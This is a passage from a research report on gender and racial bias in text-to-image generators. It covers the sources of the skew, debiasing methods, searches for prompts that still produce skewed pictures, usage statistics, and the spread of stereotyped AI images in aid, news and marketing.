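In their survey, Smith and colleagues list the text encoder, the generating network and the compression of the image as places where skew can enter. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Friedrich and colleagues found that CLIP places pictures of men closer to pictures of science, engineering and careers, and pictures of women closer to those of the arts, caregiving and family. The effect sizes were medium, at about 0.6. When they compared white men with Black women, the effects were between about 1.0 and 1.6, though one of these three results missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test used CLIP's image encoder, but Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. OpenAI trained the two encoders together, so they probably share associations, but the test is only indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion.

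Attempts to repair a model also give some evidence of where its bias arises. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) retrained different parts of Stable Diffusion and found that changing only the text encoder reduced bias well and damaged the images least. Correcting the text encoder is therefore enough to change the output, but the bias may have begun elsewhere, since a retrained encoder could learn to compensate for bias in the rest of the model.

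Smith and colleagues go further and attribute amplification to the generating network. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.68 and 2.05 points above, because a network that amplified in general should have done so with the training captions too. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't measure CLIP's own contribution because OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so it is still unclear how much the encoder and the network each contribute.

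Smith and colleagues also suspect the compression step, which may discard details that were rare in training, such as particular skin tones or facial features. This is plausible, but they don't report measuring it.

### Guidance strength and the number of steps

The same weights can produce different amounts of skew, depending on settings that most users never touch. One of them is the strength of classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

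$$\tilde{s} = s(x, y) + w\,[s(x, y) - s(x, \varnothing)]$$

Here $x$ is the noisy picture, $y$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ an empty prompt and $w$ the guidance strength. With the prompt "doctor", a higher $w$ pushes the picture towards whatever distinguishes pictures of doctors from pictures in general. If being male is part of that difference in the training data, stronger guidance also pushes the picture towards showing a man.

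In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested how guidance strength affects bias, using small models trained on deliberately skewed data. In one dataset, most handwritten digits had a background colour matched to the digit. In another, almost all "young" faces were women's and almost all "old" faces were men's. With the same weights, the models produced pictures that were less skewed than the data under weak guidance and more skewed under strong guidance. Whether a model amplifies bias therefore can't be judged without knowing the settings.

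These were toy models, and the evidence for full-sized ones is less direct. In *MineTheGap*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) raised the guidance in three versions of Stable Diffusion for 45 random prompts, and their bias score worsened each time. But the score measures how much of a prompt's possible range the pictures cover, including style and surroundings. It could worsen for pictures of doctors because the settings became less varied, even if the mix of people shown stayed the same.

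The number of denoising steps also affects the gender balance. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" with between 6 and 250 steps. As the steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality stopped improving early on, but the skew kept growing. The researchers guess that taking few, large steps introduces errors that lead some pictures to rarer results.

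Two auditors may therefore get different results from the same model if one uses 20 steps and the other uses 100. The differences are too small to explain a gap such as 99% against 56%, but they could easily explain a gap of two or three points between versions.

### Built-in instructions in newer generators

Many recent generators use a language model instead of CLIP to read the prompt. The language model comes with a system prompt, built-in instructions that tell it, for example, to describe colours and positions in detail. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, a KAIST study separate from the one on storyboards and comics, Park, An and colleagues (2025) asked whether this setup adds bias.

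One study compared four newer generators that use language models (Qwen-Image, FLUX.2, SANA 1.5 and OmniGen2) with four that use older encoders (two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1). The 1,024 prompts ranged from "A botanist" to long descriptions, and each model made ten pictures per prompt. The bias score is 0 if the people in the pictures are spread evenly over the categories and 1 if they all fall into one. The generators with language models had higher bias scores at every level of prompt detail, though they also followed the prompts better.

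The researchers then removed the system prompt. Qwen-Image's average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA's from 0.876 to 0.867, though SANA's score for gender alone got slightly worse. The researchers conclude that system prompts strongly influence the encoded text, and their measurements do show fewer gendered words in that text without the system prompt. But about 99% of the measured bias in the pictures remained, so the system prompt can't be the main reason for the gap between the two kinds of generator. The models also differ in size, age and training data.

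Another of the study's findings is weaker than it looks. The researchers had the language model turn its encoded version of a neutral prompt back into words, and the people described in those words matched the people in the pictures 64% of the time. If 75% of the people in the words and 75% of those in the pictures were men for unrelated reasons, the two would agree on gender 62.5% of the time by chance (0.75² + 0.25²).

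Changing the system prompt helped more than removing it. The researchers' method, FairPro, has the language model list the stereotypes each user prompt might trigger, then write a new system prompt for that request. It keeps anything the user specified, so "a male art teacher" remains male.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
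| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| New instruction for each prompt (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

These scores are for the plain occupation prompts, and 0.804 and 0.746 are still far from zero. A fixed instruction to be fair made both models slightly worse, which suggests that adding one such sentence may not solve the problem. FairPro adds 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA's.

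Park and colleagues also tried rewriting the user's prompt, as hosted services have done, and found almost no benefit. In their example, "A doctor" becomes "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't name a gender or an ethnicity. OpenAI's rewrites did name them, so this result is weak evidence about how well those rewrites worked.

### Editing the weights with a formula

*Unified Concept Editing* changes a small part of the model directly, without further training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the layers that connect the words of a prompt to the picture. Each of these layers multiplies the numbers for a word, $c$, by a grid of weights, $W$. To balance "doctor", the method works in rounds:

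1. It generates a batch of doctors and has CLIP count the men and women.
2. It sets a new target for the word by mixing in some of the under-represented attribute, such as "female": $v^* = W_{\text{old}}(c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p)$, where each $a$ is an attribute and each $\alpha$ its strength.
3. It calculates the weights that bring "doctor" closest to this target while leaving a list of other words as they were.
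4. It generates a new batch and adjusts the strengths. Once the shares are within five percentage points of the goal, it moves "doctor" to the list of words to protect.

The calculation in step 3 minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

with $E$ the words to edit and $P$ the words to protect. This has an exact solution, so a computer can find it in under a minute, though generating the batches takes longer. The protected list is there because similar words have similar numbers, and making doctors female could otherwise do the same to teachers.

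Gandikota and colleagues report how far the shares were from 50:50, as a fraction of 50%. Over 35 professions, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.22, roughly the difference between an 84:16 split and a 61:39 one. For doctors the figure fell from 0.78 to 0.20, and for sheriffs from 0.99 to 0.10. An older editing method, TIME, lowered the average only to 0.44. When the researchers also erased artists' styles and nudity in the same edit, the average was 0.27. A later method, in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), did better on single professions and about equally well on many at once.

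The researchers used CLIP both to guide the edits and to evaluate the results, so an image that CLIP misclassified would count as a success in both steps. They assessed race by looking at the images because they didn't trust any classifier enough to use it for counts.

These edits can have side effects. The original Stable Diffusion model drew "a black person" as a man 48% of the time and "a native american person" as a man 96% of the time, so an edit that adds Native Americans to a profession may also add men. The model also drew "a person" as a man half the time but "a successful person" as a man 88% of the time, so a balanced "doctor" could become unbalanced again when someone adds an adjective.

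### Fine-tuning towards a chosen mix

Shen and colleagues retrain the model on pictures it has just made. The user first chooses a target, which needn't be an equal split. Then the software repeats these steps:

1. The model makes a batch of pictures for a prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender, race or age of each face.
2. The software works out which pictures would have to change for the batch to match the target with the least total change.
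3. It adjusts the model so that those faces move towards their assigned group, and skips any picture whose assignment is uncertain.
4. Penalties discourage unrealistic faces and changes to the rest of the picture.

Say that a batch has four faces, which the classifier gives a 90%, 40%, 20% and 10% chance of being a woman's, and the target is half women. The cheapest solution assigns "woman" to the first two. The first already fits, so the training mostly changes the second. The full loss is a weighted sum,

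$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{img}} L_{\text{img}} + \lambda_{\text{face}} L_{\text{face}}$$

in which the terms stand for the match with the target, the similarity to the original picture and the realism of the face.

Shen and colleagues trained a model to reduce its bias using an error signal computed from its finished pictures. The signal has to pass back through every denoising step, and at first it grew so large and erratic along the way that the model had learned nothing after 1,000 rounds. They fixed this by adjusting the signal. For gender, training only five artificial "words" to put in front of every prompt removed much of the bias. They also set age to 75% young and 25% old while balancing gender and race, so the method is also useful to people who don't want an equal split.

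*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, a later audit by Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), provides independent figures. On the test prompts that Shen's team had written, the share of faces classed as white fell from 77% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 28% in the retrained version, and the share classed as Black rose from 10% to 23%. The target was 25% for each of four groups, and the "white" group also included Middle Eastern and Latino faces. The method therefore works very well on prompts like those used in training. It takes far more computation than a formula, and the version in the audit had gone through 10,000 training steps.

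### Steering each picture as it forms

*Fair Diffusion* changes the guidance without changing the weights. The software uses a table of occupations with known biases. When a prompt mentions one of them, such as "firefighter", the software picks a direction at random, for example towards "female person" and away from "male person". At every denoising step, it adds a term in that direction to the ordinary guidance. If each direction is equally likely, about half of the firefighters should be women, and users can change this proportion by adjusting the odds.

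Friedrich and colleagues count 46% to 54% women as fair, and report that their method moved the average for both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations towards that range. The method requires no training, and a user can switch it off or edit its table of occupations. Shen and colleagues object that the method can't help with occupations missing from the table. The table also wouldn't cover a prompt such as "someone fixing a bug at a whiteboard", which doesn't mention an occupation.

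| Method | What changes | Result for gender | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | Layers that link words to the picture | From about 84:16 to 61:39 over 35 professions | Under a minute per calculation, plus test batches |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | Text encoder, network or five added "words" | Near balance on similar prompts | Thousands of training steps |
| Fair Diffusion | Guidance during generation | Averages close to 46–54% women | Extra calculation for each picture and a table to maintain |

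Each team used its own prompts and measures, so the numbers in the table aren't a ranking. Anyone with a copy of the model can apply all three, but that doesn't mean many people do.

### Searching for the prompts that still fail

A debiased model may be balanced only on the kind of prompt its makers tried. Plitsis and colleagues built a tool to look for the others, called Bias-Guided Prompt Search, and first posted it in December 2025. A language model writes a prompt a word or part of a word at a time, under instructions not to mention gender or race. At each point, the software considers many continuations and scores them by

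$$J = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(A = a \mid \text{noise}_i, s)\right)$$

The first term is high when the prompt $s$ reads naturally. The second, averaged over $K$ different starting noises, is high when the pictures are likely to show the chosen group $a$, such as men. To save time, the software uses simple classifiers to estimate the group from signals inside the network instead of finishing the pictures, so the method needs access to the model. One prompt takes about 20,000 passes through the network, or 2.4 minutes on a fast graphics card, so a set of 100 takes roughly four hours.

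The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Shen's retrained version and a version corrected with DiffLens, which adjusts signals inside the network during generation. They removed prompts that revealed gender, generated ten images for each remaining prompt and counted the men.

| Source of prompts | Original model | Shen's version | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen's test prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
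| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Bias-guided search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The original model's 53% only looks balanced because the test prompts mix occupations that skew male with occupations that skew female, and the skews cancel out. Shen's version is actually balanced on these prompts, but a search for innocent-looking prompts raises its share of men to 76%, and simply asking a language model for biased prompts raises it to 73%. For race, a language model with no special instructions raised the share of white faces in Shen's version from 28% to 48%, while the search raised it only to about 40%.

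The debiasing therefore holds for the training prompts but partly wears off on others. It still helps, since 76% is much better than the original's 91%, and searches for women-heavy prompts reached at most 42% women in Shen's version.

Small additions to the prompt made a large difference in the original model. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%, and adding "focusing intently" to "artist" raised it from 58% to 79%. Some of the other examples are less convincing. A prompt about an engineer in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl" produced women, but most illustrators would draw a woman too. Another prompt describes a doctor "committed to her patient's well-being", so the filter for gendered words missed at least one. The search finds prompts that shift the output, but a person still has to decide which shifts are unfair.

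The method also has less of an advantage on newer models. On SDXL, it found prompts that gave 95% men and others that gave 83% women. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reached at most 68% and 71% men, respectively, while a language model told to be biased reached 81% and 79%. This may be because the researchers used a single noise sample for these models, instead of averaging over several, to save computing time.

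The failures can be used for further training. In a small trial, Plitsis and colleagues trained Shen's version for another 2,000 steps with prompts the search had found. A new search for prompts that produce mostly men then reached only 47% men, compared with 71% for the version trained without those prompts.

### Training new models on generated pictures

If generated pictures end up in the next model's training data, bias could in theory grow with each new model. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They replaced increasing shares of the photographs in two standard datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion, then trained image-matching and captioning models on the resulting datasets. Bias didn't rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. They suggest that the original datasets were already biased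 and that flaws in the generated pictures, such as blurry faces, may have played a part. The models they trained matched or described pictures but didn't generate any, so the experiment tests only one round of retraining, and only indirectly.

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) followed chains of models over several generations and found that minority groups could lose representation even when the first dataset was unbiased. The two results are compatible, because the outcome depends on how much real data remains in the mix. Suppose each new training set is a share $g$ of generated pictures and the rest original photographs, and each model adds $a$ percentage points to the skew it was trained on. The skew of the training data then settles at

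$$m^* = m_0 + \frac{g\,a}{1-g}$$

where $m_0$ is the skew of the original photographs. If $a$ is five points, the rise is about one point when 20% of the pictures are generated, five points when half are, and 45 points when 90% are. With only generated pictures there is nothing to stop it until everyone looks the same.

If $a$ is zero, nothing compounds, so the amplification paradox matters here too. Seshadri and colleagues measured an $a$ of about one or two points with prompts that resemble training captions, and about 12 with the short prompts that many people type. The guidance setting could raise or lower it. Shen's method also trains a model on its own pictures, but the skew shrinks because the software first pushes each batch towards a target.

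### What only the provider of a hosted service could find out

A company that hosts its model can run all of these experiments, but which ones outsiders can run depends on what the developer has published.

| Experiment | With downloaded weights | With a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Compare pictures with training images | Only if the data is public | No |
| Change guidance or the number of steps | Yes | Only if the service offers the setting |
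| Remove or replace built-in instructions | Yes | No |
| Edit or fine-tune the model to remove skew | Yes | Not without the provider's help |
| Run Bias-Guided Prompt Search | Yes | No |
| Search for biased prompts from pictures alone | Yes | Yes, at the price of the pictures |

The method for the last row is Cohen and colleagues' MineTheGap. It starts with a pool of random prompts, keeps those that produce the least varied pictures, has a language model write variations on them, and repeats. It doesn't use the generator's internals, so an auditor could run it on a hosted service, although the results might be hard to interpret if the provider rewrites prompts.

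Hosts also have a record of what people type, whereas Seshadri and colleagues had to invent their prompts. A host could take last month's underspecified prompts, find the closest captions in its training data, and calculate how much of the skew in users' images its model adds.

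## Which generators people use and where the images go

OpenAI and Google publish totals for the images users make with their tools, but neither says how many of those images show people. Nobody has a reliable total for images made with models that run on private computers.

### What the companies count

OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. In its first week, more than 130 million users made over 700 million images with it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports more than 3 billion images a week by September 2026. Two months later, the weekly figure was 4 billion, nearly 300 times what DALL·E 2's users were making when OpenAI dropped the waiting list in 2022.

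Google's figures are harder to compare because the company keeps changing what it counts. Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana has generated 5 billion images in two months* covers the first weeks after Google launched the model in August 2025. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave a running total of more than 50 billion images for all the Nano Banana models. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) gives a daily figure for Gemini. The only figure for OpenAI in May 2026 is second-hand, from Blockchain.News' *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Drives 1.5B Weekly Creations* (2026).

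| When | Company | Images | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | 700 million in a week | ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | Google | 5 billion in under two months | Nano Banana |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion a week | ChatGPT |
| May 2026 | Google | Over 50 billion to date | All Nano Banana models |
| August 2026 | Google | Over 150 million a day | Gemini |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Over 3 billion a week | ChatGPT and the API |
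| November 2026 | OpenAI | 4 billion a week | OpenAI's tools |

Google's running total of images grew by about 45 billion between October and May, or roughly 210 million a day, which is more than the 150 million a day it reported in August. Use may have fallen by August, but more likely the August figure leaves out images made with Nano Banana outside the Gemini app. OpenAI's figures for May and September are also hard to compare, because only the later one clearly includes the API.

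These are round numbers that the companies chose to announce, presumably from their own logs, and outsiders can't check them. They leave out Midjourney, Adobe, Meta and every other provider. They are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

Usage figures are a poor guide to the number of stereotyped pictures. Nano Banana is mainly known as an editing model, and the figure Google gave for its early success was 200 million images edited (9to5Google, 2025). OpenAI promotes its own model in the same way, with a prompt that shows users what they would have looked like in the 1980s. Someone who uploads a selfie for this has already decided who will be in the picture, so the model doesn't supply a default person.

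India is the biggest market for ChatGPT Images 2.0, and people there made more than a billion images in under a month, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI told reporters that self-expression and storytelling drove much of this use, and Free Press Journal lists cinematic portrait collages among the most popular formats. If underspecified prompts about people produced a tenth of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images, that would be 400 million a week, or 4 million if the share were one in a thousand. OpenAI has published nothing that rules out either figure.

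The Indian figure also makes the American workforce look like an odd baseline for OpenAI's pictures.

Image generation grew when it became part of an app that people were already using for other things. Price explains little of the growth. In April 2025, OpenAI charged developers about 2 to 19 cents for a square image, depending on quality, compared with about 3 cents for a DALL·E 2 image in 2022.

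### How much comes from open-weight models

In August 2023, Everypixel Journal's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day* gave the best-known estimate, that 80% of AI images come from Stable Diffusion. It attributed 12.59 billion of the roughly 15 billion images made since 2022 to tools built on Stable Diffusion.

Nearly all of that 12.59 billion is an estimate. For Midjourney, Everypixel assumed 30 jobs a second, based on an outside estimate of 20 to 40. It applied Midjourney's pattern of use to the 10 million users that Stability AI claimed, which gave 690 million images. It then applied the same pattern to the models that people had uploaded to GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai, adjusted the result using Civitai's download figures, and got more than 11 billion images.

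Nearly nine tenths of the Stable Diffusion total is extrapolated from a different company's product. If that 11 billion is ten times too high, Stable Diffusion's share drops from 80% to about 48%. Everypixel says the estimate is rough, but people who repeat the 80% figure usually leave that out.

Open-weight models can't have an 80% share of generated images in 2026. OpenAI and Google together now report about 5 billion images a week, so open-weight models would have to produce about 20 billion a week to reach that share. That is more than Everypixel estimated for all generators in their first year or so.

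Two newer sources measure popularity, but neither separates open-weight models from the rest. Poe, an app that offers more than 100 AI models, published usage data in early 2025. VentureBeat reported that Black Forest Labs' Flux models received close to 40% of the app's image requests and Google's Imagen 3 almost 30%. The share of DALL·E 3 and the Stable Diffusion models had fallen by nearly 80% as more models became available. But only some versions of Flux have public weights. youngju.dev (2026), a developer's blog, lists Schnell and Dev as open and Pro, Ultra and Kontext as available only through an API. Poe's data also excludes images people generate on their own computers.

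The other source is Artificial Analysis, whose 2025 adoption figures Aigazine reports as 74% for Google's Gemini, 64% for OpenAI and 37% for Black Forest Labs. These add up to well over 100%, so they must be the share of respondents who use each provider at all. A company that tried Black Forest Labs' Flux once would count the same as one that uses it all day.

Images can be counted on Civitai, a site for sharing open-weight models and the images made with them. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 40.6 million images that users had posted there by January 2025, in a little over two years. OpenAI's users now make that many in under two hours. This comparison understates open-weight output because it includes only the images posted to Civitai, and nobody knows how many its users made for each one they posted. Even so, hosted services very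 probably produce most of the world's AI images today.

### Hundreds of thousands of modified models

Hugging Face had about 56,240 text-to-image models in early 2025 (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*). Many were fine-tuned versions that hobbyists and small companies had uploaded, and the original model's developer has no control over those versions.

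Civitai had even more models, 231,252 in January 2025 by Wagner and Cetinic's count. Only 9,948 of them were checkpoints, complete models that can make pictures on their own. The other 221,304 were adapters, small add-on files that change what a checkpoint draws. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites a study that found more than 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion on the site. Some models are on both Civitai and Hugging Face, so adding the two sites' totals would count those models twice.

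The pictures on Civitai have a very different skew from the one in tests of occupations. Wagner and Cetinic ran a classifier on a sample of 40,636 images and found 6.24 women for every man, so about 86% of the people were women. The women looked 24 years old on average and the men 31. Civitai's own ratings put 80% of the images posted in December 2024 above its level for all ages, up from 41% in January 2023. (Software that detects sexual content flags women wrongly more often than men, so some of the gap between the sexes in these ratings may not be real. In the sample, 85% of the pictures of women and 74% of those of men were above that level.)

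Much of this reflects what people ask for. A generator that draws mostly men as engineers is filling in a detail the user left open, whereas most of Civitai's users presumably wanted the images of women they posted. The argument about teachers and other innocent users therefore doesn't fit this case very well. The images still spread a stereotype at scale, and a better default would do little about it.

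The modified models seem to have worse defaults, though. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes, and the contrast was stronger than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on which most of the ten are based. The study used a single random seed, so each model produced only one picture per prompt. That is weak evidence about any one model, but a result that appears in most of the ten is less likely to be chance.

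Captions may be part of the reason, as they were for the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training data. People who train an adapter usually let software write the captions. Wagner and Cetinic could identify that software for about 11,000 popular models, and in more than 70% of them the captions matched the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual tags.

### A test of 103 models

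Vice and colleagues tested 103 open-weight models released between August 2022 and December 2024 to see whether such models were becoming more or less biased as their number grew. Each model generated three pictures of each of 100 random objects. Another program captioned each picture, and the researchers compared the objects in the caption with those in the prompt.

The study defined bias broadly, as any tendency to draw things that the prompt didn't ask for. Its test doesn't count men and women or use a census baseline, so it can't show whether a model stereotypes doctors.

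It has three measures:

- **Distribution bias** ($B_D$) shows how evenly the unrequested objects are spread. If a model keeps adding the same few things, the score is low. Confusingly, a high score means less bias.
- **Jaccard hallucination** ($H_J$) is the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture. If the prompt mentions an apple and a table, and the picture shows an apple, a table and a book, two of the three objects match and the mismatch is one third.
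- **Generative miss rate** ($M_G$) is how often a classifier fails to recognise the requested object in the picture.

The researchers combine them as

$$B_{\log} = -\left[\ln B_D + \ln(1 - H_J) + \ln(1 - M_G)\right]$$

and a lower result, further below zero, means less bias. These are the averages for each type of model:

| Type of model | Combined score | Hallucination | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
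| General-purpose | −1.60 | 0.52 | 0.2% |
| Photorealistic | −1.59 | 0.54 | 0.04% |
| Art | −1.16 | 0.62 | 5.4% |
| Animation and anime | −1.15 | 0.60 | 8.3% |

General-purpose models improved over the 28 months, photorealistic ones stayed about the same, and art and animation models got worse. Vice and colleagues point out that the decline is partly by design. A model trained to draw one anime character gets a terrible score if it draws that character when asked for an apple, even though its maker intended this. These trends are averages, and scores varied widely among the art models. One of them, Inkpunk Diffusion, had the best score of all 103 models.

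Stable Diffusion improved unevenly. Its combined score, where lower is better, went from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in version 2.1 and −1.77 in version 3.5 Large. But SDXL, released between versions 2.1 and 3.5 Large, scored −1.45, worse than version 1.4. It added or omitted fewer objects than version 1.4, but the ones it added were less varied. SDXL was the most popular of the Stable Diffusion models whose scores appear in the paper's main table, by a measure that combines likes with recent downloads.

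The same method can detect gender differences if the prompts mention people. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, used prompts such as "a person wearing a watch" and counted the words in the captions. For Stable Diffusion, "man" appeared 1,326 times and "woman" 940 times. For Kandinsky, another open-weight model, the counts were 2,033 and 536. Running those prompts on all 103 models would show whether the fine-tuned ones stereotype people more than the originals do, which the test with objects did not show.

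### Which fixes people install

Several of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025 were made to fix bad pictures. Two for badly drawn hands had more than 300,000 downloads each, and a general one called EasyNegative had 594,253.

None of the 30 had a tag that mentioned diversity or demographic balance. The last adapter on the list had 150,484 downloads, so any debiasing adapter on Civitai had fewer. Civitai had reported 214 million total downloads to Everypixel by August 2023, so any such adapter accounted for less than 0.1% of them. This limit doesn't apply to debiased versions that researchers share elsewhere, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, and one download can lead to any number of pictures. Still, the 20% adoption assumed in the earlier example about software developers looks very optimistic for a fix that users have to find themselves.

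The contrast with hands makes sense, because a hand with six fingers is much easier to notice than a skew in who appears. People do want some control over who appears. An adapter that makes a person look older or younger had 365,261 downloads. But it helps users get the one picture they have in mind, and it doesn't improve the balance across a hundred pictures unless the user is thinking about all of them.

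Old models also stay in use for a long time. In January 2025, after the official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had disappeared from Hugging Face, at least 21 of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai were made for that model. An adapter needs a compatible checkpoint, which gives people a reason to keep the old model. Download counts are cumulative and favour older adapters, so the 30 most downloaded may not have been the 30 most used.

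Similarly, after Civitai banned models that imitate real people, about 5,000 of them turned up on Hugging Face, according to reporting that Wagner and Cetinic cite, and people presumably kept others on their hard drives. The users who moved those models were trying to keep something forbidden, whereas most people who stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably had a setup that worked and saw no reason to change it.

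### Pictures of poverty

The best-documented use of stereotyped AI images is in charity work. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that AI-made pictures of extreme poverty, children and survivors of sexual violence were filling stock photo sites, and that leading health charities were increasingly using them (Down (2025), in *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*). Critics call pictures that use suffering to win pity or donations "poverty porn".

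Much of the evidence comes from Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. He, de Laat and colleagues wrote about it in a short Lancet Global Health editorial, *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (2025). Alenichev has collected more than 100 AI-made images from aid campaigns, according to Particle.news' *AI ‘Poverty Porn’ Spreads From Stock Sites to Aid Campaigns*. The United Nations took down a video that mixed real footage with AI re-enactments of sexual violence. A Plan International video with AI imagery was still online when PetaPixel published *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025), though the children's charity has since issued guidance on such images.

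The collection proves that the practice exists at large organisations. It doesn't cover all the pictures charities use, so it can't show what share are AI-made or whether those are more stereotyped than the photographs they replaced. Charities had argued about demeaning photographs for years before AI-made images appeared.

Cost and consent seem to be the main motives. A photographer has to travel and ask a real child's family for permission, as darpe.me notes, while a generated image requires neither. One argument for generated images is that no real child's suffering is shown on a poster. But a generated picture still shapes donors' idea of what an African village looks like, and may be less accurate than a photograph.

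Bianchi and colleagues worried about people who get a stereotype without asking for one, and that concern, too, only partly applies here. Somebody who types "starving child in a refugee camp" has asked for most of what comes back, although the prompt leaves the child's skin colour and the state of the huts to the generator. Stock libraries then sell the picture to people who didn't write the prompt. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, writes that these images are clearly marked as AI, so buyers know what they are getting. Benest finds that more alarming, because it means there is a market for them.

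Others think the technology gets too much of the blame. An essay on redasadki.me, Reda Sadki's site about global health, argues that the real problem is the colonial attitudes of organisations such as Plan International and the World Health Organization, which approved these campaigns. The essay is surely right about who is responsible, since a charity's communications team can look at a picture before publishing it. But cheap generation may still have made a difference. If tight budgets used to keep some of these pictures from being made, organisations with the same attitudes now produce more of them.

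The discussion continued at a panel in February 2026, where Noah Arnold of the photography-ethics organisation Fairpicture spoke of a crisis of trust and of fakes good enough to trouble the forensic teams of major news outlets (Sadki, 2026, *Artificial intelligence, real racism*).

### News, marketing and the missing name of the generator

News sites have used AI-made pictures from the same kind of source. The University of Technology Sydney describes how a regional German site, Nordhessen-Journal, published AI-made war pictures, apparently believing they were real stock photographs. Other sites used AI-made pictures of the war in Gaza from Adobe Stock without labelling them. Complaints about these cases mostly concern deception. Nobody seems to have measured whether the pictures also stereotyped the people in them.

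The ordinary uses that matter most to the argument about scale are less visible. OpenAI said in April 2025 that Canva, a design service with 230 million users, was exploring its image model, and that the marketing-software company HubSpot was exploring it for sales material. Google mentions small businesses that make marketing material with Gemini. A brochure showing a smiling software developer would come from tools like these and would not normally make the news. None of the documented cases comes from a classroom either, so the teacher with the worksheet is still an invented example.

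| Where the pictures appeared | Kind of generator |
|---|---|
| Aid campaigns (United Nations, Plan International) | Unknown |
| Stock libraries (Adobe Stock, Freepik) | Unknown |
| News sites (Nordhessen-Journal, pictures of Gaza) | Unknown |
| Marketing and design software (HubSpot, Canva) | Hosted |
| Civitai's gallery | Mostly open-weight |

The generator is unknown only in the three uses with documented harm or deception. A buyer can see that a stock picture is AI-made without learning whose model made it. These cases therefore can't be evidence against either open release or hosting.

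Watermarks could help researchers trace where images from hosted services end up. Google's SynthID puts an invisible mark in the pixels, and by May 2026 it was in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Pichai, who also announced that OpenAI was adopting it. Google was adding detection to Search and Chrome. With a detector, a researcher could take 10,000 pictures from charity and news sites, count how many carry the mark, and compare the people in them with those in the rest. The count would be a minimum for generated images, because open-weight models needn't add a watermark, so the unmarked pictures could include their output as well as photographs and drawings.

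## Experiments on people who view stereotyped images

Stereotyped pictures on charity posters and stock sites matter to the argument about scale only if seeing them changes people. Experiments show that it can, but the changes are mostly small, and researchers have usually measured them within minutes of viewing. Results for AI-generated pictures are also less consistent than earlier results for image search.

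### Image search and estimates of who does a job

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) describes an experiment in which Americans estimated what percentage of the workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, the researchers showed the same people eight pictures from Google for an occupation, controlling how many showed women. Participants picked the best picture for an imaginary business presentation and then estimated the percentage again.

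The second estimate depended mostly on the first, but the pictures had some influence:

$$e_2 = 0.074 + 0.803\,e_1 + 0.070\,s$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two estimates of women's share and $s$ is women's share in the pictures, all written as fractions. If two people start with the same estimate, and one sees only women while the other sees only men, their estimates end up seven percentage points apart. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap could be from about two to twelve points.

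Real skews are rarely that extreme. In Gupta and Brown's tests of Stable Diffusion, at most 3% of the pictured programmers were women, compared with 22% of American programmers. By Kay's formula, seeing those pictures instead of realistic ones would lower a viewer's estimate of the share of programmers who are women by 1.3 points (0.070 × 19).

### Searching for pictures instead of text

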